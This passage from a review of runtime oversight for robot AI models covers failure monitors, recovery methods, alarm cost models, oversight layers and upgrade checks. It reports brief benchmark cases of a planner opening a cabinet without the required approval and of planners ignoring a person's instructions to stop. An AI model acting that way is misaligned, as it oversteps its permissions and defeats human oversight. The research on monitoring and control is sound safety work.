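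Li and colleagues then tested whether image unfamiliarity improves a monitor that already uses time, joint positions and movements. They ran 1,248 new fixed-length episodes of two tasks, one with a carrot and one with a spoon, using monitors they had trained beforehand and did not adjust. Adding image unfamiliarity raised AUROC by 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), which means the monitor correctly ranked about 35 more of every 10,000 pairs of a failure and a success. This was less than 0.02, which they had set before the test as the smallest gain of practical value. AUROC rose on the spoon task but fell on the carrot task. An earlier test with 416 episodes did not meet its own conditions because one task had only four successes left to compare.

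The result means that a good score for a camera-based monitor is weak evidence that the camera was needed. It doesn't show that cameras are useless for monitoring, because the test covered one simple image measure and two simulated tasks. The VLA also uses its cameras to choose movements, so the record of movements already contains some of what the cameras detected.

### What survives, and which checks to run

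Time-weighted accuracy distinguished FIPER from the clock better than balanced accuracy did. The clock never significantly beat FIPER on it, and did clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel, because a clock can only go off late. A clock could still score slightly higher than FIPER on Stacking (0.646) and PushT (0.570) if someone chose its alarm time with knowledge of the test episodes.

The audit did not cover progress probes or ReAP, but both have elapsed time built into them. A progress probe includes it directly in its score. ReAP trains on a risk target that stays at zero in successful episodes and rises steadily from zero to one in failed ones, so it may partly learn to recognise long episodes. VLA-TuG requires an alarm to precede the marked failure, which is harder to achieve using elapsed time alone, except where the failure is a lack of progress.

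Li and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone credits a monitor with early warning from vision:

- State how episodes end, what the time limit is, and what share of successes and failures reaches it.
- Calculate the best score that a clock could achieve from the episode lengths.
- Run a clock through the monitor's own calibration and alarm rules.
- Compare episodes still running at the same moment, with the number of successes and failures left, and report individual tasks as well as the total.
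- Disclose whether the test episodes influenced the choice of settings, and give a result for episodes that did not.

The last check matters because FIPER's published procedure is to choose settings by their results on the test episodes. When Li and colleagues chose the settings using half of the episodes and tested on the other half, time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on Pretzel.

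Elapsed time is still legitimate evidence of failure. If carrying a glass usually takes 20 seconds and the robot has already taken a minute, something is probably wrong. A timer costs almost nothing, so every robot should have one. A manufacturer that wants credit for a more complex monitor should show which failures it detects before the timer would have gone off, and how many more false alarms it raises.

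### Whether an alarm comes in time to help

Li and colleagues conclude that useful early warning is still unproven. Proving it would require reliable failure times for each episode and a measurement of how long before failure the alarm reaches the part of the robot that has to respond. VLA-TuG's test counts an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment of failure. The kitchen robot in the earlier example needs 0.6 seconds to react and stop, so such an alarm would come too late to save the glass.

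The benefit of acting on alarms is equally uncertain. In the physical tests of ReAP, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but let the robot continue, which was necessary to learn whether each alarm was correct. Podolinsky and colleagues interrupted robots in a few demonstrations. In one, the monitor raised an alarm as a gripper approached a mushroom badly. The system paused the VLA and adjusted the arm, and the robot then grasped the mushroom. The team presents these cases as illustrations and did not measure how often such corrections help or spoil an attempt that would have succeeded.

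Most of these benchmarks also define failure as not completing the task. A robot that drops a glass on someone's foot counts the same as one that hesitates until time runs out, and a robot that scalds someone while delivering tea counts as a success. A monitor trained on such labels may therefore help a robot complete more tasks without making it safer for the people around it.

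## Tests of holding back, repairing and undoing actions

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot can hold back the next movement, correct the one under way, or go back and try again. Methods of all three kinds raised success rates in simulation, and tests on physical arms also found gains. Going back usually returns the robot to an earlier position but leaves the objects where they are. One large simulation study found that stopping at every alarm usually did more harm than good, although that result depends on how harmful a missed failure is.

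### Holding back a movement until its conditions are met

Some movements are hard to take back, such as letting go of a glass. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CommitFlow*, hold such movements back until the robot's measurements confirm the physical conditions they depend on. When one robot arm hands an object to another, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers list the conditions for each stage in advance. The giving arm may open its gripper only once the receiving arm has a grasp.
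2. A small network uses recent depth-camera images and joint positions to estimate which stage the task has reached and whether each condition holds.
3. The VLA proposes an action chunk, and the software marks each part of it as "keep", "correct" or "hold". Without a confirmed grasp, the giving gripper stays closed while the receiving arm keeps moving.
4. A second network proposes a small correction to the receiving arm's path. The software applies the weakest version that brings the arm into a position typical of successful attempts.
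5. The robot measures again, and the gripper opens only if the new measurements confirm the grasp. If no correction is good enough, the gripper stays closed and the robot looks again.

On ten simulated two-armed tasks with 100 attempts each, CommitFlow raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 53.2% to 75.9%. The gains varied widely between tasks. Success rose from 24% to 66% at handing over a block, but only from 58% to 60% at handing over a microphone. CommitFlow also raised the success rate of LingBot-VLA, a stronger model, from 81.4% to 86.6% over 11 tasks, though it slightly lowered success at one of them.

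It is unclear how much of this gain comes from holding movements back, because Zhao and colleagues did not report a version that only held movements back. On six of the tasks, π0.5 alone averaged 54.3%. It reached 66.8% when it recomputed its movements from fresh measurements, and 80.0% when the learned correction was added, so about half of the improvement came without the correction.

A successful repair doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish the task. In 150 cases where π0.5 had to grasp an object again after a correction, it did so in 100 but completed the task in only 70.

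Engineers could require the kitchen robot to check that the table supports the glass before it opens its gripper. They would have to write such conditions for every kind of task, and the robot would need camera data good enough to check them. Zhao and colleagues list blocked views and faulty depth readings among the main weaknesses. Holding still can also be the wrong response, for example when the robot is already pouring.

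### Going back and trying again

After something goes wrong, a robot can return to a point from which the task usually works. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) chooses these points in advance. A vision-language model marks moments such as the completion of a grasp in videos of human demonstrations. During the task, software tracks which of these moments the current situation most resembles. If successive action chunks disagree too much, the robot moves straight back to the joint positions it had at the last marked moment, discards its old plan and starts again from there. On three simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 56.7% to 73.3%.

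*CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a VLA to estimate its progress through each subtask. Near the end of a subtask, a vision-language model examines two camera views and decides whether the robot should continue. If a cup has slipped out of the gripper, for example, the robot returns to the start of the grasping subtask by replaying its recorded movements in reverse. It then computes several possible action chunks and chooses the one most similar to the others.

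Tests of the method used LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with changed cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions. Success rose from 65.0% to 86.0% with π0.5, and from 65.2% to 72.6% with a version of OpenVLA. Some of this gain may come from retraining and from choosing among several chunks, rather than from going back.

Neither method is a complete rollback. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that backtracking does not restore the objects, so the VLA has to continue from the changed scene. Two failures from other tests illustrate the problem. In *RESETTLE* (2026), a bowl hit a drawer and fell, but recovery began only after the arm had moved on, and the robot never dealt with the lost bowl. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a robot knocked over a bottle it was supposed to pour from. It repositioned its arms for the rest of the attempt, but the bottle stayed on its side.

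Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, measured how often robots overcome such problems. They collected 2,178 failures that had arisen while AI models attempted simulated tasks, then tested whether six models could still complete the task from there. In one set of tasks, π0 succeeded in:

- 56.4% of cases where it only had to repeat the movement;
- 41.9% where an object had moved slightly and the robot had to adapt;
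- 24.6% where it first had to restore an object's position or state;
- 8.4% where it first had to clear something else out of the way.

The robots were much better at retrying a movement than at repairing what the movement had disturbed. No model exceeded 12.4% on the last kind of failure in any set of tasks. Shorter action chunks helped because the robot looked again sooner. Training on human demonstrations of recovery improved OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, by only 0.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

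### Rollback in a simulator

*Learning to Undo* shows what complete rollback could achieve if it were available. A learning program crosses a small grid beside a cliff in one test, and drives a taxi around a grid to pick up and deliver a passenger in the other. If a step turns out much worse than expected, the program returns to the state before that step. Over 100,000 episodes per version, falls from the cliff dropped from 2.2 to 0.004 per episode, and illegal pick-ups and drop-offs from 110 to 0.07.

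However, the program observes the outcome of a step before deciding whether to undo it. In the taxi test, it used about 111 rollbacks per episode, almost the same as the number of illegal actions without rollback, so it probably made about as many mistakes as before and undid nearly all of them. A robot can't always undo a step after seeing its outcome, for example when it has dropped a glass on the floor.

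The tests also included a penalty for hard-to-reverse actions, and a robot could use this penalty without an undo operation. Without rollback, the penalty made the results slightly worse, with about 8% more falls. Rollback alone did at least as well as the full method. *Learning to Undo* acknowledges that returning to the previous state can be difficult in real systems, so its figures provide little evidence about robots.

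### Repairing a movement before it is too late

A robot can also correct an action chunk while carrying it out. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict how the camera images should change if the chunk goes to plan. If the real images keep differing from the prediction, perhaps because an object is slipping, the VLA rewrites the rest of the chunk. The rewrite takes about 0.3 seconds, during which the robot continues with the old movements.

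For each failed attempt, Liu and colleagues define an irreversibility time, after which none of the repairs they tested can save the task. An alarm is timely if it comes after the problem begins and early enough for the repair's movements to start before the irreversibility time. This time depends on the repairs tested, so a better repair could move it later. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from physical impossibility.

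CheckVLA was tested in simulated kitchens where objects or the robot's base were pushed, the robot's joints were shifted, or things the robot needed were moved. With a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, CheckVLA raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of the attempts that would otherwise have failed. The typical timely alarm left about 1.3 seconds to spare after the time needed to compute the repair.

Most timely alarms still did not save the task. A single repair rescued 16.9% of attempts that would have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. If a share *x* of the attempts with an alarm would otherwise fail, the repair does more good than harm when

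0.169*x* > 0.028(1 − *x*),

which means that *x* must exceed 14%. A cruder repair, which ignored the movements the robot would make while the VLA was computing, rescued 10.1% and spoiled 8.9%. It would help only if at least 47% of these attempts were going to fail.

Computing delays considerably reduced the benefit of repairs. When the robot could make repeated repairs, it completed 55.8% of disturbed attempts with no delay, 47.6% with a delay of 0.3 seconds and 31.4% with a delay of one second. It completed 34.0% when it ignored the alarm and waited for the next regular chunk, so a repair that takes a second to compute can be worse than waiting.

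Faster computing would not prevent every failure. In a sample of 140 remaining failures, a late or missing alarm was the main cause in 31.4%. In another 23.6%, recovery was physically impossible before the new movements could start. Light disturbances were recoverable in 90.4% of cases and severe ones in only 42.1%.

CheckVLA still improved the robot's performance overall. On 50 undisturbed tasks, it averaged 36.1% success, compared with 27.6% for a version that recomputed its movements about as often but at fixed intervals. The timing of these recomputations therefore seems to matter, not just their frequency.

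### The recoverability horizon

CheckVLA's repair tests start from the first alarm, while *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested alternatives throughout the attempt. The researchers ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 in 1,562 simulated episodes, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the model between action chunks. To test the alternatives, they restored 10,083 of these states and ran 128,340 continuations, or branches, from them.

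The VLA continued without interruption in some branches, while in others a fixed script first made the arm pause, lower and release whatever it was gripping, back away and pause again before the VLA resumed. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the branches differ, and each branch had only the time left in the original episode.

The recoverability horizon is the last saved moment from which some available response is still likely enough to succeed. Let *V*(*s*ₜ) be the success probability of the best available response from the state *s*ₜ at time *t*. For a required probability *τ*, the horizon is

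*H* = max{*t* : *V*(*s*ₜ) ≥ *τ*}.

Suppose a glass starts to slip in the kitchen robot's gripper. If the best response would succeed 80% of the time if started at six seconds, 55% at eight and 20% at ten, the horizon for *τ* = 0.5 is eight seconds. An alarm at nine seconds would correctly predict the failure but come too late to make success likely. If the chance of success is below *τ* at every saved moment, the attempt has no horizon.

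Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used *τ* = 0.5 and a cautious estimate of each probability, so two successes in four branches were not enough. The table shows how many failed episodes had at least one recoverable moment.

| Model and condition | Failed episodes | Recoverable if the VLA continued | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
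| OpenVLA-OFT, noise added to its movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more noise added | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first condition, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable if the robot could use either response, compared with 14 if it could only continue. The script also moved the horizon later, by a median of 40 steps in the 13 failures that had a horizon with both responses. But it did not change the number of recoverable failures for π0.5, and it reduced the number when noise had caused the problem. One likely reason is that the script uses 20 to 30 of the episode's 220 steps and may make the robot release an object it was holding correctly.

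When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran more branches for 20 failures, the script's chance of success fell and later rose again in eight of those failures. A robot that can't recover now may therefore be able to recover a few seconds later, for example when an object has stopped rolling.

### When stopping costs more than it saves

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the cost of stop-and-reset to assess whether it is worthwhile. In this response, the robot abandons the attempt at every alarm, someone restores the starting position, and the robot tries again. The researchers set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of time so that a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, a typical success took 97 steps, so each step costs *c* = 0.1/97, or about 0.00103.

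The monitor in their main example raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. Its results were:

| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail, *p* | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures with an alarm, *d* | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average step of those alarms | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Step at which failed attempts end | 220 | 220 |
| Average step of false alarms | 61.9 | 62.7 |
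| Step at which those attempts would have succeeded | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| Cost per completed task without a monitor | 0.297 | 0.255 |

A failed attempt needs a reset with or without an alarm, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time. For OpenVLA-OFT, this saving is

*S* = *c*(220 − 133.0) = 0.090.

A false alarm adds a reset and the cost of completing the task again from the start, but saves the rest of the interrupted attempt. Its cost is

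*F* = 1 + 0.297 − *c*(116.0 − 61.9) = 1.241.

One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from almost 14 correct ones. In an average attempt, the monitor saves *pdS* through correct alarms and loses (1 − *p*)*fF* through false ones, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. The two are equal at the break-even rate

*f*\* = *pdS*/((1 − *p*)*F*) = (0.1372 × 0.879 × 0.090)/(0.8628 × 1.241) ≈ 1.0%.

The monitor had an actual false-alarm rate of 7.25% and raised the cost per completed task by 0.0835, or 28%. For π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

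Even an ideal detector has little room for error. If it recognised every failure at the first step, *d* would be 1 and *S* would be 220*c* = 0.227. With the same false alarms as above, the break-even rate would be 2.9%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found break-even rates of 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms come. The rate would be lower for a more reliable robot. If only 5% of OpenVLA-OFT's attempts failed and everything else stayed the same, it would be about 1.1%.

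On the two LIBERO-Plus conditions, no tested monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. Standard measures of detection and timing still favoured the same monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. A timer that stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168 added 0.0038 to the cost per task, far less than the monitor above. Every failure in these experiments ran to the time limit, as in the clock audit described earlier.

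Stopping can be worthwhile when failures are more common. With added noise, one monitor lowered the cost in three of six tests, and lowered it most where 34% of attempts failed. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut their extra cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but no monitor was clearly worthwhile on LIBERO-Plus even then.

### If a missed failure can injure someone

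The cost model counts only time and resets. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the cost assigned to time, the main monitor still cost more than it saved with OpenVLA-OFT. They did not include injuries, which would change the result much more.

Suppose that each failure the robot is allowed to continue causes an average harm of *h*, measured in resets, and that stopping at an alarm prevents a share *q* of this harm. A correct alarm then saves *S* + *qh* instead of *S*. A false alarm also becomes more expensive, because it leads to another attempt that may itself fail and hurt someone. The average number of failures per completed task is *p*/(1 − *p*), so the break-even rate becomes

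*f*\* = *pd*(*S* + *qh*)/((1 − *p*)*F* + *ph*).

The table applies this formula to OpenVLA-OFT.

| Average harm per unstopped failure, in resets | Ideal detector that prevents all harm | Tested monitor, if it prevents all harm | Tested monitor, if it prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 57% | 50% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 93% | 82% | 8.2% |

If the monitor's alarms prevented all harm, its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25% would be worthwhile once *h* exceeded about 0.6. If one failure in 1,000 injured someone, that rate would be worthwhile as long as an injury counted as more than about 600 resets. At two minutes per reset, that is 20 hours of work, and most people would consider a serious injury much worse. The limit of 2.0% to 3.3% therefore applies to harmless failures, such as running out of time, and should not be used to set alarms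 that protect people.

However, as *h* grows, the break-even rate approaches *dq*, the share of harm that the monitor prevents across all failures. If the tested monitor prevented less than about 8% of the harm in the failures it caught, its false alarms would not be worthwhile however serious the injuries were, because the extra attempts would cause more harm than the alarms prevented. This could easily happen with a monitor that waits for the gripper to stop making progress, since it would usually react too late to a collision.

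The formula also assumes that stopping is harmless and that injuries happen only in failed attempts, neither of which is always true. Manufacturers should therefore set separate alarm thresholds for task failures and for danger to people. The robot could respond to a task failure by trying again or asking for help, with a threshold that depends on how much the lost time matters. More false alarms are acceptable when people may be in danger, but the robot has to respond quickly and safely, for example by slowing down while keeping the pan level.

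### Results on physical robots

Tests on real robots compare separate attempts because nobody can restore a physical kitchen exactly and try a different response. CommitFlow raised the success rate of π0.5 from 50% to 63% for putting an eraser in a container and from 40% to 50% for stacking three bowls, with 100 trials per task. If that means 100 trials for each version, chance could explain either difference, but a difference this large across both tasks combined would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. In one bowl-stacking example, π0.5 alone released the bowl while it was off-centre, whereas CommitFlow moved the bowl into place first.

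The evidence from physical robots is stronger for going back. Zheng and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on six tasks, with 20 attempts per task for each version. In half of the tests, an operator disturbed every attempt, such as by nudging objects or reopening drawers, until part of the task had visibly failed.

| Version | Success without disturbance | Success with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
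| No return | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Another alarm, same return points | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Same alarm, return only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The choice of return point mattered much more than the choice of alarm. Going back only until the alarm cleared achieved almost nothing, because it left the robot on the path that had led to the failure. In tests with disturbance, Rewind-IL had its weakest result in folding a towel, where the robot succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 20% without Rewind-IL.

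These disturbances were relatively easy to correct, since a robot can close a drawer again or pick up an object that has moved. The route back was also clear, so the arms could return in a straight line. In a busy kitchen, the cook might be standing in that path, so limits on speed, force and distance would also have to apply during the return. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to check the state of the scene before a return.

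CycleVLA averaged 91% success on three physical tasks. In separate tests, it corrected about 80% of the failures the researchers caused, for example by moving the target and putting a different object in its place. *ARMADA* (2025), which combines rewinding with human help, shows the limits of this approach. If the robot fails to hang a mug on a holder, the mug may land on its side, which makes the task difficult even for human operators.

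Like the alarm benchmarks, the physical tests of CommitFlow and Rewind-IL counted only completed tasks, so they don't show whether the robots became safer. A manufacturer could learn more by turning off the response to a random half of a robot's alarms while it handles plastic cups in an empty room. What happened after the ignored alarms would show how many of them were false, and comparing the two halves would show how often the response rescued or spoiled an attempt. The manufacturer could then calculate the break-even rate from its own records, but it would still need a separate assessment of what could go wrong around people to estimate the cost of an injury.

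## Simulations of complete oversight layers

Researchers have mostly tested alarms, confidence reports and repairs one at a time, but a working robot needs all three at once. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* proposes putting them in a single layer outside the AI model. The model can propose any action, but only the layer can pass commands to the robot. All the evidence for this design comes from simulation, and several of the main results follow from numbers its designers chose.

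### One request through the layer

The robot's abilities come in packages, such as "navigate" or "grasp". Each package has a description that lists the permissions it needs, its level of risk, the conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and how to undo it. Suppose the kitchen robot's AI model asks to grasp a glass while a cook is working nearby. The request then passes through six components:

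1. The admission check confirms that the package exists, suits this environment and has the necessary permissions. It can accept, reject or postpone the request, or refer it to a supervisor.
2. The policy check examines details such as force, speed and location. It can allow, modify or deny the request, or escalate it to a person. Here it modifies the grasp to use less force and move more slowly, so the model doesn't have to plan again.
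3. The execution watcher follows the movement. When the cook steps too close, it raises an alarm and the arm pauses.
4. The human override interface lets a person approve the next step, stop the robot or take control. Once the cook has moved away, the robot continues.
5. The recovery manager chooses a response if the glass starts to slip, such as a limited number of retries, a safer arm position or a return to an earlier safe state.
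6. The audit log records the request, the changes to it, the alarms, any human decisions and the outcome.

The rules depend on an environment profile. For example, a robot might be free to move under a simulation profile but need approval for the same movement under a profile for spaces shared with people.

Much depends on how well engineers write the package descriptions. The published example gives "release and retract" as the way to undo a grasp. That works for a cup standing on a table, but it would break a glass the robot has already lifted.

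*Harnessing Embodied Agents* proves that no command can reach the robot without passing the first two checks. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that there is no other route to the motors, and it doesn't show that the approved commands are safe.

### Results of the simulated trials

The simulation ran 1,000 trials per method with a robot arm on a mobile base. Half of the trials included an action the robot was not authorized to take. The other half each included one of six problems during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The comparison included imitations of two published filters, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check a robot's plans only before execution. In the table, "unsafe continuation" is the share of runtime violations after which the robot carried on unsafely.

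| Method | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Runtime violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each package | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
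| Complete layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The complete layer was no better than the two filters at intercepting unauthorized actions, because all three used the same admission and policy checks. The filters detected no runtime violations because they had no component for detecting them. The fairest comparison for the complete layer's runtime detection is therefore with the checks inside each package, which detected 35.1% of violations.

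No method refused an authorized action, but authorized and unauthorized requests were clearly distinct in the simulation, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* predicts some wrong refusals in real use. It also reports that rollback succeeded in only 53.3% of cases, compared with 90.7% for recovery overall. The rollback figure includes packages that have no way to roll back; the others succeeded in 88% to 92% of attempts.

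### A detection rate set in advance

The simulated watcher doesn't have to recognize a violation from camera images or force readings. It detects each one with a preset probability *s*ᵢ, which depends on the environment profile *i*. If profile *i* applies in a share *w*ᵢ of trials, the expected detection rate is

Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ = 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 60%.

The simulation produced a detection rate of 61.3%. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* attributes the small difference from the expected rate to violations that last long enough for the watcher to get another chance to detect them. The result thus confirms that the program works as designed, but it is almost no evidence of how many violations a real watcher would detect.

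To show that the result did more than restate the setting, the researchers varied the detection probability from 0 to 1 in every profile. The detection rate rose from 0% to 96.4%, and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6% to 0%. They describe this as a genuine trade-off because a more sensitive watcher would raise more false alarms. But they didn't measure false alarms, so the highest sensitivity looks best in their results. For harmless failures, the cost study in the previous section found that a false-alarm rate of about 3% could be enough to make stopping not worthwhile.

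The starting value of 79.6% is also hard to reconcile with another test, in which removing the watcher raised unsafe continuation to 100%, because a watcher that detects nothing should give the same result as no watcher.

The lowest detection rate, 24.8%, was for people coming too close. The watcher ignores people unless its sensitivity is above 0.7, which was true only in the profile for shared spaces. A sensitivity of 0.9 in a quarter of the trials would give 22.5%, close to the actual result, so the figure doesn't mean that the layer would miss three out of four people in a canteen. But a robot left in its test profile after a repair would ignore everyone, so detection of people should stay on in every profile.

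The simulation is more useful for checking how the components work together than for estimating the detection rate. Removing the recovery manager, for instance, reduced successful recovery from 93.0% to 31.1% but hardly changed detection. The alarm tests described earlier are better evidence of the detection rate because those monitors had to work from the robot's actual data.

### Filters and rules that depend on the scene

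Turning on a microwave is safe with soup inside but dangerous with a metal fork inside, and a fixed rule about microwaves can't distinguish the two cases. *RoboSafe* (2025) therefore uses a second AI model to write rules for each situation. The model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves similar past cases and writes a short check in code, for example that the robot isn't holding a knife. An ordinary program runs the check before the robot acts and blocks the action if the check fails.

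Other rules cover the order and timing of actions. The robot may have to take out the fork before it starts the microwave, or turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If it breaks such a rule, the system inserts the missing action into the plan.

*RoboSafe*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested this method in a household simulator with three planners based on GPT-4o. The table shows averages across the planners. AgentSpec uses rules written by people, and ThinkSafe has an AI model judge every action.

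| Safeguard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

The fixed rules seldom interfered with safe tasks but missed most hazards. ThinkSafe caught most hazards but made the robot nearly useless. RoboSafe avoided both problems, at least for hazards visible in a single scene. On longer tasks with hazards that developed over several steps, it raised the share of safe plans only from 10.0% to 36.7%. A rule in code also depends on the model recognizing what is in the scene. If the model overlooks the fork, the program will run correctly, but its check won't cover the fork.

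The original RoboGuard, from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), starts with three broad rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. According to *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%.

SafeGate, a filter introduced in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), acts even earlier. It accepts, rejects or defers a person's command before the AI model writes a plan. If it accepts the command, a formal contract sets safety constraints for the task. Even a perfect filter before execution can't respond if a cook steps in front of the robot after it starts moving.

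### Seven measures of control

A robot can complete its task and still do something it had no permission to do. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes a robot that has to move a mug from a counter to a table but can't see it. One planner opens a cabinet of fragile items without the required approval, finds the mug and finishes the task. Another asks a supervisor first, gets approval after 1.2 seconds and also finishes. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would give both the same score.

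EmbodiedGovBench, from the same research group as the oversight layer, instead has seven measures:

- whether the robot uses only the abilities it is authorized to use;
- whether it responds properly when conditions deteriorate, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable;
- whether it recovers from failures without breaking rules;
- whether its rules still work in a new setting;
- whether it stays within its permissions after a software upgrade;
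- how quickly it responds to human intervention;
- whether its records show what happened and who authorized it.

Qin and colleagues tested five of these in 125 simulated household scenarios. A planner with added oversight scored 0.94 out of 1, while three planners without it scored between 0.58 and 0.72. But it completed only 69.6% of its tasks, while the others completed 88.0% to 89.6%.

Part of this loss comes from oversight working as intended. In 25 scenarios, a person told the robot to stop or change what it was doing. The planner with oversight responded to every instruction and completed 52% of the tasks, while the same planner without oversight ignored every instruction and completed all of them. These scenarios account for almost half of the 20-point difference in task success.

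The scores are weaker evidence that oversight makes a robot safer. The planner with oversight had components built for what the benchmark measures, and Qin and colleagues also wrote the policies that determined the right answers. When conditions deteriorated, that planner detected 88% of the changes, the same as a planner that writes its own control code and has no oversight. All four planners scored at least 0.997 for recovery, although each completed fewer than half of the recovery tasks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use.

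### Checking a new version before it takes over

An oversight layer can approve every action and still miss a bad software upgrade. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, give the example of a new grasping package that uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. Each grasp stays below the force limit, so the layer allows it. But anomalies become more frequent, and the rollback procedure no longer works properly because it relied on the alignment check.

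Their upgrade process compares a new version with the old one in four respects:

- whether the rest of the software can still use it;
- whether existing rules cover everything it can do;
- whether it behaves much as before;
- whether the robot can still recover from its failures.

After registration and these checks, the new version runs in an isolated test, then in shadow mode, where it receives live data but doesn't control the robot. If it passes, it takes over under continued monitoring. The system can restore the old version if problems appear.

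In simulations of an arm that grasps, aligns and places objects, the four checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. Shadow mode accounted for 40% of the problems found in testing, all of which the isolated tests had missed. After six rounds of upgrades, the results over 15 runs were:

| Upgrade policy | Task success | Unsafe activations |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% |
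| Install every upgrade | 72.9% | 60% |
| Check every upgrade | 67.4% | 0% |

Qin and colleagues' averages suggest that checking preserved only about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading, or 1.9 of 7.4 percentage points, although they conclude that it preserves most of it. This estimate is rough because results varied so much between runs. The process may be too strict. In another test, it blocked every faulty upgrade but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. The published table labels these figures as faulty upgrades wrongly accepted, which can't be right if the process blocked them all.

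Restoring the old version, which reverses only the software change, worked in about 80% of cases. Hardware changes need similar checks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a successful test with one gripper or payload doesn't show that the system will work with another.

### For and against a separate layer

The best argument for a separate layer is that people can inspect and change it without retraining the AI model. A safety engineer can read the rule that limits gripping force, test it with thousands of invented requests and tighten it the same day. After an accident, the log can help investigators determine whether the model proposed a bad action, a package failed or a rule was missing. The log would include the model's proposals, which the record required by the Machinery Regulation can leave out.

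Other designs separate these roles too. In *ETA* (2026), an AI agent chooses an action, a separate interface decides whether to allow it, and the system records every step. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) has a separate program supervise each session but leaves physical safety to protection close to the motors. This division is sensible because limits on speed and distance have to work even if the supervising program is slow or has crashed. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, finds that no single research field it surveyed provides a complete layer connecting model outputs, evidence about the surroundings, physical limits and permission to act.

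The main argument against relying on such a layer is that its rules need correct information. A rule against moving near people is useless if the layer depends on the same blocked camera as the VLA. The layer also works best when the robot's abilities come in separate packages that it can approve, and a VLA that turns images directly into movements has none. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* acknowledges that the layer would then have to limit the movements themselves, for example by restricting their speed or the space they may use, much as the safety filters described earlier do.

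Delay is a smaller problem for simple rules. The admission and policy checks took less than a microsecond in the simulation, and passing messages between programs on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. Both are short compared with a 20-millisecond control step, but they exclude the time needed to detect a person or an object, which is usually the slow part. RoboSafe reports 0.15 seconds per action, compared with 0.13 without it. An extra 0.02 seconds is surprisingly little for a method that consults a large AI model, so the figure may not include the time the model takes to write the rules.

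If the oversight layer crashes, the design in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* halts all actions. Freezing partway through an action can be dangerous, so each package needs a tested way to stop, which a controller outside the layer can carry out.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) raises the concern that a safeguard for a robot that can do almost anything may need an equally broad understanding of safety, and that a robot that keeps asking people instead can overwhelm them with questions. Giving the oversight layer this understanding probably means adding another large AI model, as RoboSafe does, which makes the layer harder to inspect. A reasonable compromise is to keep permissions and physical limits in simple fixed rules, and let the second model add restrictions but not remove them.

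### Trials on physical robots

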